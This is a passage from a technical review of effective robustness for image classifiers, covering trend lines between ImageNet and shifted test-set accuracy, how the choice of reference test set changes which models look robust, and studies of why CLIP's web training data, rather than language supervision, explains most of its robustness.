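$$\text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale would eventually predict impossible scores. The logit has no such limits.

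R², the usual measure of how well a line fits, is the share of the variation between models that the line explains. For the standard models, it was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the main frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on the main frames of YTBB-Robust, whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models and on several other kinds of data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. For most kinds of data, they found a line about as precise as ImageNetV2's. Old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same lines as neural networks. Making a model larger, training it for longer or varying its share of the training data between 1% and 80% moved it along the line but not off it.

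Theory had not predicted this. The known guarantees only limit how much a model's accuracy can differ between two distributions, based on some measure of the distance between them. Two models with equal accuracy on one test set could still differ widely on the other.

Mania and Sra proposed one explanation, which *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarises. Models' accuracies on two test sets fall on a line if the same kinds of image are about equally common in both sets and a better model rarely fails on an image that a worse model gets right. On this account, the lines are a sign that most benchmarks contain only mild shifts.

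### Effective robustness, with an example

The fitted line gives the accuracy that an ordinary model should reach on the shifted set. If x is a model's reference accuracy, its expected shifted accuracy is

$$\beta(x)=\text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \text{expit}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where w is the slope of the line, b is its intercept, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit w and b to standard models only, leaving out those with special robustness training or extra data. Effective robustness is then the difference between a model's actual and expected accuracy on the shifted set:

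$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose a supervised model scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2, which correspond to logits of 1.10 and 0.53. If the line through these logits has a slope of 1, its intercept is 0.53 − 1.10, or about −0.57. A model with 76% on ImageNet has a logit of 1.15, so the line predicts a logit of about 0.59 on ImageNetV2, or about 64% accuracy. If the model actually scores 70%, its effective robustness is about 6 points. These accuracies are close to the real figures for ordinary ImageNet models and for OpenAI's CLIP.

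With a slope of 1, the shift multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every model, here 0.57. The loss in percentage points still varies with accuracy:

| Reference accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Loss in points | Shifted accuracy divided by reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.0% | 14.0 | 0.77 |
| 76% | 64.3% | 11.7 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 83.6% | 6.4 | 0.93 |

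All three models have an effective robustness of zero, though the 90% model loses less than half as many points as the 60% model. Measured against this line, the 80% model in Taori and colleagues' example has an effective robustness of about +6 points, and their 90% model has about −8.

Miller and colleagues use the probit function, which is based on the bell curve, instead of the logit. In the example, both predict 64% for the 76% model. For a 90% model, the probit predicts 82.6% and the logit 83.6%, so the choice can change the prediction by about one percentage point when a model is much more accurate than those used for the fit.

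Because of sampling error, a score of 70% on ImageNetV2's 10,000 images has a 95% margin of about 0.9 points either way, and a score of 50% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust's 1,109 videos has a margin of about 3 points. An effective robustness of 1 point on a single test set is therefore weak evidence that a model is more robust.

### Relative robustness

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice, because a change in training could lower accuracy on both test sets and lower the reference accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity. If f′ is a model that someone has made by applying a robustness method to a model f, the relative robustness of f′ is

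$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f')-\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

This is just the gain in shifted accuracy, with no line involved.

Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. In adversarial training, a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to fool it. On the neighbouring video frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the original networks were more accurate on these frames on average.

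Relative robustness has no obvious value for CLIP, because CLIP is not derived from a supervised ImageNet model. An evaluator has to choose a model to compare it with, and the result depends on that choice.

### Other calculations under similar names

Some researchers divide shifted accuracy by reference accuracy instead of fitting a line. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) did this for 326 models, averaging over five test sets of sketches, renditions and other stylised images. They found that vision-language models were strong on this measure. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) calls the ratio itself "effective robustness". It points out that the ratio and the distance from the line rank models identically when their reference accuracies are equal, but can disagree when those accuracies differ.

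The ratio can mislead by ranking a model with no effective robustness above one that has some. In the example above, the model that scored 76% and then 70% has 6 points of effective robustness and a ratio of 0.92, while an ordinary 90% model has no effective robustness but a ratio of 0.93.

*CLIMP* (2026), which introduces a CLIP-style model with a different network design, reports "average robustness" as the mean accuracy over five ImageNet variants. The model's best version reached 35.2%, 2.0 points above the best competing design. This average helps in choosing a model, but because it isn't adjusted for reference accuracy, a higher score may reflect a better classifier overall rather than greater robustness.

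### Matching the classes and the labels

The reference accuracy has to be measured on the same classes as the shifted set. ResNet-50 is 56 points less accurate on ImageNet-R's renditions than on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. Compared with its accuracy of about 76% on all 1,000 classes, the loss would be only 40 points. Taori and colleagues calculate the reference accuracy on the matching subset of classes for each test set.

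*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) used each ImageNet variant in turn as the reference. For example, a model trained on ImageNet-R's 200 classes was tested on ImageNet-Sketch's 1,000. Every average effective robustness was negative, which the paper attributes to the missing classes.

The size of a zero-shot model's advantage also depends partly on ImageNet's labelling errors, which affect some models' reference accuracy more than others'. The relabelling of March 2026, for instance, raised SigLIP 2's accuracy by 3.0 points, from 84.1% to 87.1%, but hardly changed that of the supervised EVA-02. On the line from the worked example, that rise increases the expected shifted accuracy by about 4 points. If its shifted score stayed the same, SigLIP 2 would lose about 4 points of effective robustness without any change to the model.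 Correcting the labels of the shifted set as well could restore some of them.

### CLIP's result in 2021

Before CLIP, few models were far above the line. Among the accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested, training on much more data gave the largest gains on newly collected photographs, but these were only 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. One model trained on Google's 300 million JFT images was 0.2 points below the line.

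Radford and colleagues reported a much larger effect. They averaged accuracy over the seven shifted sets and compared it with average accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes. A ResNet-101, which has the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model, made five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. An ideally robust model would be equally accurate on both. All the zero-shot CLIP models lay well above the line for ImageNet models and shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

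The 75% figure is a best case for an average over very different tests. On ImageNetV2 alone, CLIP models close only about half of the gap. The average also includes ImageNet-A, which consists of images selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and that accuracy rises steeply among models more accurate than ResNet-50. They therefore fitted two straight lines instead of one. ResNet-101 is only slightly more accurate than ResNet-50, so ImageNet-A probably adds a good deal to the difference between ResNet-101 and CLIP.

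*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) first averages each model's accuracy over the shifted sets and then fits one line to the averages. Fitting a separate line for each set instead would show which sets a model's robustness advantage comes from.

Radford and colleagues expected zero-shot models to be more robust because a model that has never trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns specific to it. They cautioned that the result did not prove that supervised training on ImageNet causes the gap, since CLIP also differs in the size and variety of its training data and in its use of language. They also noted that a zero-shot model can still exploit a misleading pattern that its training data and the test set share.

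### Changing the reference reverses the ranking

The calculation uses ImageNet as the reference for every model and treats it as "in-distribution", meaning that the test images come from the same source as the model's training data. That is true of a supervised ImageNet model, but CLIP learned from web images with captions. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested whether this difference matters by changing the reference.

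One study trained supervised models on ImageNet and CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. It held out some YFCC images as a second reference test set and evaluated both groups of models under distribution shift on ImageNetV2.

The web-trained YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, because their line lay above the ImageNet models' line over most of the range. When the YFCC images were the reference, the order mostly reversed and the ImageNet models looked more robust.

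A mismatch between a model's training data and the reference makes the model look robust. Suppose a web-trained model and an ImageNet-trained model both score 50% on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet's own photographs, the web-trained model scores 58% and the ImageNet-trained model 62%, because only the latter was trained on photographs from that dataset. The line therefore predicts a lower ImageNetV2 score for the web-trained model, so its 50% looks robust. If the reference is web photographs instead, the ImageNet-trained model scores lower on the reference, so its 50% looks robust.

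Shi and colleagues also found this reversal without any web data or text, when they compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. On newly collected CIFAR-like photographs, the ImageNet models seemed more robust with CIFAR-10 as the reference and less robust with ImageNet as the reference.

### Two references at once

Shi and colleagues proposed predicting shifted accuracy from both references together. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the web test set, the expected accuracy is

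$$\beta(x,y)=\text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

and effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus the expected one:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f),\text{acc}_2(f)\big)$$

On the logit scale, this fits a plane in three dimensions instead of a line in two. To get models with many different combinations of x and y for the fit, they trained on parts of each dataset and on mixtures of ImageNet and web data in different proportions. One comparison used YFCC and the other used 15 million pairs from LAION. The table gives average effective robustness in points over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. They left out ImageNet-A because of its filtering.

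| Comparison | Training data | ImageNet as the only reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| | Both | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| | Both | 3.32 | 0.16 |

The ImageNet models have negative scores in the third column because Shi and colleagues fitted the line to all the models in a comparison, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted it only to supervised ImageNet models. The LAION models' advantage over the ImageNet models was therefore 11 points, almost twice 5.96. With two references, the difference was 0.02 points.

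The plane also predicted accuracy far better than the line. In the LAION comparison, the improvement was greatest on the stylised test sets:

| Shifted test set | R² with ImageNet alone | R² with two references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 |

On ImageNet-R, adding accuracy on LAION's images as a second predictor alongside ImageNet accuracy cut the average prediction error from 9.2 points to 1.3 and raised R² from 0.22 to 0.98. A second variable always improves a fit to the same data, but rarely by this much. Accuracy on LAION's images evidently contains information about renditions that accuracy on ImageNet's photographs lacks.

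A stricter test is to apply the plane to models not used to fit it. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points with one reference to 1.3 with two. ImageNet-R was the exception, where it fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. The remaining robustness could be real, or the plane could be less reliable for models unlike the small ones used to fit it. For SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with a method that learns from images alone, effective robustness fell from 10.6 points to 3.2. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about SLIP, because its extra training also changes which images the model sees.

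### What a user gains either way

If web-trained models have zero effective robustness with two references, their accuracy on sketches is about what one would expect from their accuracy on web images and on ImageNet together. They may still be better at recognising sketches. For a user who needs to sort sketches, a model with 70% accuracy is more useful than one with 50%, whatever the cause of the difference. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) similarly describes an ideal model as having both high effective robustness and high accuracy on the shifted set.

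The two-reference result changes the explanation for web-trained models' high scores on sketches. If these models follow the same plane as the others, their scores don't require a special ability to generalise. Sketches may simply be less unusual for them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP's ability to generalise fell to roughly that of ImageNet-trained models when its training images were all of one kind. Web-trained models may therefore lose their advantage on pictures that are also rare on the web.

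The right reference depends on the question. ImageNet alone is enough for choosing between two models with equal ImageNet scores, because the one with higher effective robustness will do better on the shifted set. Testing whether a training method helps a model handle unfamiliar images requires a reference that accounts for the data each model was trained on.

Shi and colleagues admit several limits to their method:

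- **The training data must be known.** OpenAI never released CLIP's 400 million pairs, so nobody can build a matching reference for the model that set the 2021 record. The result covers CLIP models trained on YFCC and LAION, and it applies to OpenAI's only by analogy.
- **The web test labels came from captions.** A program assigned a YFCC or LAION image to an ImageNet class when its caption matched the class name. No person checked the labels. A model trained on the same kind of captions may have learned when people mention an object as well as what it looks like, which would raise its score on this reference.
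- **The references must resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted set.** This is plausible for ordinary photographs from ImageNet and YFCC compared with sketches. It is less plausible for LAION, which contains many sketches of its own.
- **Each pair of training sets needs its own fit.** With more training sets, the method needs more reference sets and many more trained models.

They recommend keeping the single reference for models that share a training set, but many researchers also keep it for CLIP. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of methods that adjust CLIP during testing, still labels ImageNet "In-Distribution" and measures shifts against it.

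### When the line fails or slopes downward

Both versions of effective robustness need a dependable trend, and some datasets do not have one. Miller and colleagues found no useful line on Camelyon17, where models must detect breast cancer in tissue images and the shifted images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Some synthetic shifts, such as added random noise, also broke the pattern. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models that were not.

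Teney and colleagues describe five patterns that can appear when researchers plot many models:

| Pattern across models | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, so better models are better on both sets |
| Vertical line | Several features work equally well on the reference set, but only some work on the shifted set |
| Low horizontal line | The shift is so severe that nothing the models learned carries over |
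| No clear trend | As for the vertical line, but reference accuracy varies too |
| Falling line | A feature that helps on the reference set misleads on the shifted set |

An earlier large study had reported the first four patterns but no falling line. Teney and colleagues found falling lines on Camelyon17 by sampling models differently. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, the versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals were less accurate on the new one. The trend became obvious when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another.

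When Teney and colleagues plotted all the networks together but kept only the versions trained for ten passes over the data, the points formed a vertical line instead of a falling trend. Earlier researchers could therefore have missed falling trends because of the models they chose. The team also found some inverse correlation on four of five further datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), links breakdowns of the usual trend to noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer.

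Models with higher reference accuracy can do better on shifted images overall but worse on a large subset of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and searched the shifted images for such a subset. On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between reference and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

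The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up 77% of the X-rays, about 47% of a set of online comments and 30% of VLCS, a collection of everyday objects. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches, it made up only 6%, or 250 images. Of these datasets, PACS is the closest to ImageNet-Sketch.

Several checks suggest that the negative correlation in the selected images is not due to chance or to merely collecting the hardest images. The researchers chose each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation weakened but remained negative when the two groups had entirely different network designs. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero. It is less clear what the selected images have in common,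 because language models gave inconsistent descriptions of how they differ.

Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the reversal. On the selected subsets, their correlations with reference accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models were not knowingly trained on either set of images, so both sets may have been equally new to them, or both may have been in their training data. The same uncertainty makes it difficult to choose a reference.

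These studies did not test the ImageNet variants, but accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises almost perfectly in line with accuracy on ImageNet. Salaudeen, Chiou and two co-workers argue that such a line is a weakness in a test. The Stanford research institute HAI illustrates the problem in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, a model may learn to recognize the ground instead of the animal. A new test set will expose this only if it breaks the link, for example by showing camels on grass. If it keeps the link, relying on the ground helps on both sets and every model stays on the line.

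*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features such as the background, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audited still showed accuracy on the line. A model with high effective robustness on one of these datasets may therefore depend on the background as much as any other model.

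### Severity of mistakes as a predictor

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, compare supervised and vision-language models using the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet, rather than its accuracy, as the predictor. They call ImageNet a "reference anchor" and do not assume that CLIP-type models were trained on similar data.

The method uses WordNet's tree of categories. For a true class y and a wrong prediction y′, it finds the lowest common ancestor, which is the narrowest category that contains both. For an ostrich mistaken for a flamingo, that is a group of birds. For an ostrich mistaken for a lion, it is a much broader group of animals. The distance is

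$$D(y',y)=I(y)-I\big(\text{LCA}(y,y')\big)$$

where I is the information content of a category, which is larger for narrower categories. The model's score is the average distance over all the images that it gets wrong, and a lower score is better.

The reasoning is that a model that recognises an ostrich by its long legs and neck will confuse it with other birds, while one that relies on the grass around it will confuse it with other things that stand on grass. A drawing of an ostrich still shows the legs and neck, but it may leave out the grass.

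Across 36 supervised models and 39 vision-language models, this score on ImageNet had a strong linear relationship with accuracy on five shifted test sets. On ObjectNet, one trend fit both kinds of model, whereas ImageNet accuracy did not explain why vision-language models did better. The method needs one reference test set and no knowledge of the training data, so researchers can apply it to OpenAI's CLIP, unlike the two-reference method.

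However, a good predictor of shifted accuracy does not necessarily measure robustness. Web-trained models may make milder mistakes on ImageNet because they have seen more varied pictures of each class, which may also explain their higher accuracy on sketches. The correlation would then be useful for choosing a model, but it would not show whether the model can handle kinds of pictures it has never seen.

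## Which part of CLIP's training made it more robust

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet classifiers in several ways, any of which could have contributed to its high effective robustness. Radford and colleagues had found that the design and size of the image encoder made no difference. Fang and colleagues examined five other candidates: the amount of training data, the kind of data, the use of language during training, the prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They concluded that the kind of data accounts for almost all of the gain in robustness.

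### The amount of data

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 300 times as many images as are in ImageNet's training set. Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size as the cause of CLIP's robustness, because earlier work had shown that a model trained on a smaller share of the same data stays on the same trend line.

A simple mathematical model by Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, suggests why the amount of data drops out. It has two classes and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. In each dataset, the two classes differ along some direction: θ in the training data, θ<sub>1</sub> in the ordinary test set and θ<sub>2</sub> in the shifted one. For large datasets, the accuracy on test set k follows

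$$\text{probit}(\text{acc}_k)=\rho_k\cos(\theta_k,\theta)\cdot\frac{\rho\,\alpha}{\xi}$$

Here ρ<sub>k</sub> and ρ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in the test set and the training data, α² is the number of training examples per input dimension, and ξ is the randomness that the training method adds. The final fraction is the same for both test sets, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\text{probit}(\text{acc}_2)}{\text{probit}(\text{acc}_1)}=\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

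More data increases α and moves the model along a line, while a different kind of data changes θ and therefore the line. Real networks are far more complicated, but experiments with them show the same pattern.

### The same photographs with captions or labels

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and human-written text. They took the 14.2 million web addresses in a 2011 release of ImageNet, kept those of Flickr photographs in the 1,000 competition classes, and retrieved each photograph's title, description and tags from Flickr. They then removed profane text and images outside the standard training set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs, about 36% of the standard training set. The text names the photograph's class 94% of the time.

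They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the photographs and their text, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the photographs and their labels. The table includes classifiers trained on only some of the photographs because their ImageNet accuracy is close to CLIP's.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all photographs | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
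| Classifier, 30% of photographs | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Classifier, 40% of photographs | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Classifier, all photographs | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

CLIP scored between the two smaller classifiers on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, below both on sketches and above both on ObjectNet. Overall, it followed roughly the same trend lines as the classifiers and was far below OpenAI's CLIP models.

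Half a million captions might be too few for a text encoder to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the training with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million captions. Keeping that encoder frozen raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 38.3% but did not improve effective robustness. Replacing the Flickr text with prompt templates raised accuracy to 50.5%, also without improving effective robustness.

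### Web photographs without their captions

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, starting from data that does make CLIP more robust and discarding most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, the set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and trained in two steps:

1. SimCLR, a method that uses no text, trained a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph.
2. A simple text search turned captions into labels. If a title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, the photograph received that label. This labelled 1.7 million photographs, or 11% of the set, and the researchers trained the network on them as an ordinary classifier.

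The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models kept just over half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, and their effective robustness was similar.

The labels were very rough, with no photographs in 47 of the classes and 280,351 in one. The test did not remove language completely, because the labels came from captions, but no part of the network processed a sentence.

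Most of ImageNet also comes from Flickr, so the website cannot explain why YFCC produces more robust models. The difference more likely comes from how the photographs were selected. ImageNet's makers searched for particular objects and had crowd workers check the results, whereas YFCC contains whatever people uploaded. Fang and colleagues conclude that language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied images without paying anyone to label them.

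### Prompts and the contrastive loss

The researchers tested over a hundred prompt variations on one trained CLIP model. They changed the templates, class names, number of synonyms per class and number of templates in the ensemble, and added random words to some prompts. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy.

Effective robustness can rise even when a model gets worse, because of the shape of the trend line. In the worked example, a model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2 is 6 points above the line. If random guesses replaced half of its answers, its scores would fall to about 38% and 35%. The line predicts only 26% on ImageNetV2 for a 38% model, so effective robustness would rise to 9 points. Fang and colleagues found that the gains from prompts matched those from mixing in random guesses.

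To test whether the contrastive loss made CLIP more robust, the researchers examined SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three related methods that learn from images alone. When trained on ImageNet, all three showed little or no effective robustness. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images and uses no contrastive loss, did somewhat better but remained far below CLIP. The researchers could not explain why.

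*CNS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, also suggests that the training method has some effect. It tests classifiers on gradually stronger image changes, such as snow and cartoon style. Among models trained without language, with the same network design and training data, those pretrained on the images without labels (by methods including MAE) and then trained on labels were more robust than those trained on labels alone.

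### Mixing sources of images

Fang and colleagues changed where the images came from but did not vary their diversity directly, and they compared only two sources. Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to six, training CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each.

| Source | Origin | Shifted sets where it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | None |
| LAION | Web pages | ImageNet-R |
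| Conceptual Captions (CC12M) | Web pages | ImageNet-R |
| Shutterstock | A stock-photo website | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch |
| RedCaps | Reddit | ObjectNet |
| WIT | Wikipedia | None |

No source was best on every shift, and on ImageNetV2 the models from all six sources followed the same trend line. Mixing sources did not combine their strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION were between the two single-source models in robustness. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same trend line as this mix, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

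Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on a different source, gave nearly the same trend as training a single model on the mixture. A developer could therefore estimate the effect of adding a new source without retraining on all the data.

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for LAION's success. LAION's makers used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score how well each image matched its text, and discarded every pair with a similarity below 0.3. In Nguyen and colleagues' mathematical model, filtering data with a more robust model makes the model trained on that data more robust, but no more robust than the filtering model. They did not test whether unfiltered web data would have produced a less robust model.

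Mixing data from several websites may not give a better mixture of image styles, so these results don't necessarily contradict the idea that variety helps. Adding Flickr photographs to LAION, for instance, probably reduces the share of drawings. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied the styles directly while keeping the amount of data about the same. They added clip art, infographics, paintings and rough doodles to ImageNet-Captions and tested the models on sketches.

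| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Variety improved accuracy on a style that the model had never seen, but seeing sketches of the right objects helped considerably more. The results held for two other base datasets and two other image encoders. Some added styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy, which agrees with Nguyen and colleagues that adding more kinds of data does not always help.

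### When captions improve image features

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) tested whether captions help a model learn useful image features, which is a separate question from effective robustness. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, they compared CLIP with SimCLR on the same images, using the same image encoder and image alterations. The main remaining difference was that CLIP matched each image to a caption, while SimCLR matched it to another altered copy of the image. They then trained linear probes on 12 other classification tasks and averaged the accuracies.

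When trained on about 120,000 COCO photographs, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. Each photograph has five captions, and drawing one at random at each training step raised CLIP's average to 61.3%. But when trained on 100,000 YFCC photographs, CLIP averaged only 34.7%, while SimCLR averaged 55.5%.

The gap came largely from the captions. COCO's were written by crowd workers who were told to describe the important parts of the picture, whereas YFCC's come from Flickr users, who rarely describe what is visible. When the researchers had a captioning model describe the YFCC photographs, CLIP's average rose to 54.8%, and to 58.8% with five generated captions per photograph. More data also made up for poor captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at roughly 50,000 images on COCO, 200,000 on Conceptual Captions and 500,000 on YFCC, and additional images did not let SimCLR catch up.

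### The case for detailed captions

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest argument that language itself adds robustness. Suppose nearly all training pictures of cows show green grass. Grass looks much the same everywhere and cows vary, so grass is the easier clue for a supervised classifier to learn. CLIP must also match each cow picture to its own caption and no other. Grass does little to distinguish one cow picture from another, so CLIP has to learn more about the cows.

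Xue and colleagues prove this for a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and two classes, which they label +1 and −1. The similarity between an image and the prompt for class y′ is approximately

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,y'z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,y'z_{\text{spu}}$$

where z<sub>core</sub> is the value of the real feature (the cow), z<sub>spu</sub> is the value of the spurious feature (the grass), σ² is how much the real feature varies within a class, and p is the share of training images in which the spurious feature goes with its usual class. If σ = 1 and p is close to 1, the real feature has twice the weight of the spurious one. On test images where the background is random, the simplified CLIP then scores at least 81%, and no model could exceed 85%. Supervised training scores at most 67%.

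This advantage disappears if the captions leave out how the cows vary. If the captions contain only the word "cow", σ² drops out of the formula and both features have nearly equal weight. The model can also learn from details about other classes. For example, it can learn that trees need not be green from a caption that mentions bare trees behind a wolf.

The experiments are much narrower than the claim. In one, the researchers put 99.5% of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 on blue backgrounds and 99.5% of the digits 5 to 9 on red. When tested on randomly coloured backgrounds, CLIP's method beat supervised training only if the simulated captions described the digits in enough detail. In another, they trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using COCO and Conceptual Captions. CLIP's method gave higher effective robustness than supervised training on shifted versions of ImageNet, and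 replacing the captions with class labels reduced it. But the networks trained with CLIP's method were less accurate on ordinary images, so the two methods scored about the same on the shifted ones.

The two sides partly studied different kinds of captions. One rocking chair in ImageNet-Captions has the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a description with no information about how the chair looks. Fang and colleagues show that ordinary Flickr text like this adds almost no robustness. Xue and colleagues' theory predicts little benefit from such text, so this result does not refute it. The result leaves open whether detailed descriptions would add robustness.

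They do disagree about OpenAI's CLIP. Xue and colleagues attribute its robustness partly to its loss and captions. But OpenAI collected its captions from the web, as the makers of YFCC did, and the YFCC classifier matched a CLIP model's effective robustness without processing captions as language. On present evidence, the data better explains the gain that OpenAI reported in 2021.

### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

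Kempf and colleagues also trained supervised classifiers on their mixtures of styles. The classifiers became more robust as variety increased, but CLIP stayed ahead. The researchers suggest that richer captions could explain the difference, although their captions for drawings and paintings were only templates. Some of these templates named the style, as in "a sketch of a dog", which a class label does not do. This may have helped CLIP separate the object from the style.

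Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses only images, on the same 10 million web images with the same network design. With linear probes, CLIP scored 65.8% and DINO 66.4% on ImageNet, and they scored 53.0% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2. Language made a large difference only on some fine distinctions, such as car models, where CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%. The two models' similar scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 support Fang and colleagues, but ImageNetV2 is a weak test because models trained on all six of Nguyen and colleagues' data sources showed the same relationship between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy.

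*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, October 2026) added language to ordinary supervised training without using captions. A frozen language model turned a description of each class into a vector, and an extra penalty pushed the similarities between images toward the similarities between their classes' descriptions. For models trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose from 58.7% to 65.6% and accuracy on ImageNet-R from 10.6% to 15.0%. On the logit scale, the gain was larger on ImageNet-R (0.39) than in ordinary accuracy (0.29), but the paper did not fit a trend line, so it is unclear whether the ImageNet-R gain exceeds what the higher ordinary accuracy predicts.

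### Features inside robust models

Differences between robust and non-robust models are also visible in their internal features. *Interpreting CLIP* compares 39 models, including CLIP models trained on web data, the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, and supervised ImageNet models. It looks for outlier features, which are entries in an image's vector that are far larger than the rest. The measure is kurtosis:

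$$\text{Kurtosis}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\frac{h_i^{(n)}-\mu_n}{\sigma_n}\right]^4$$

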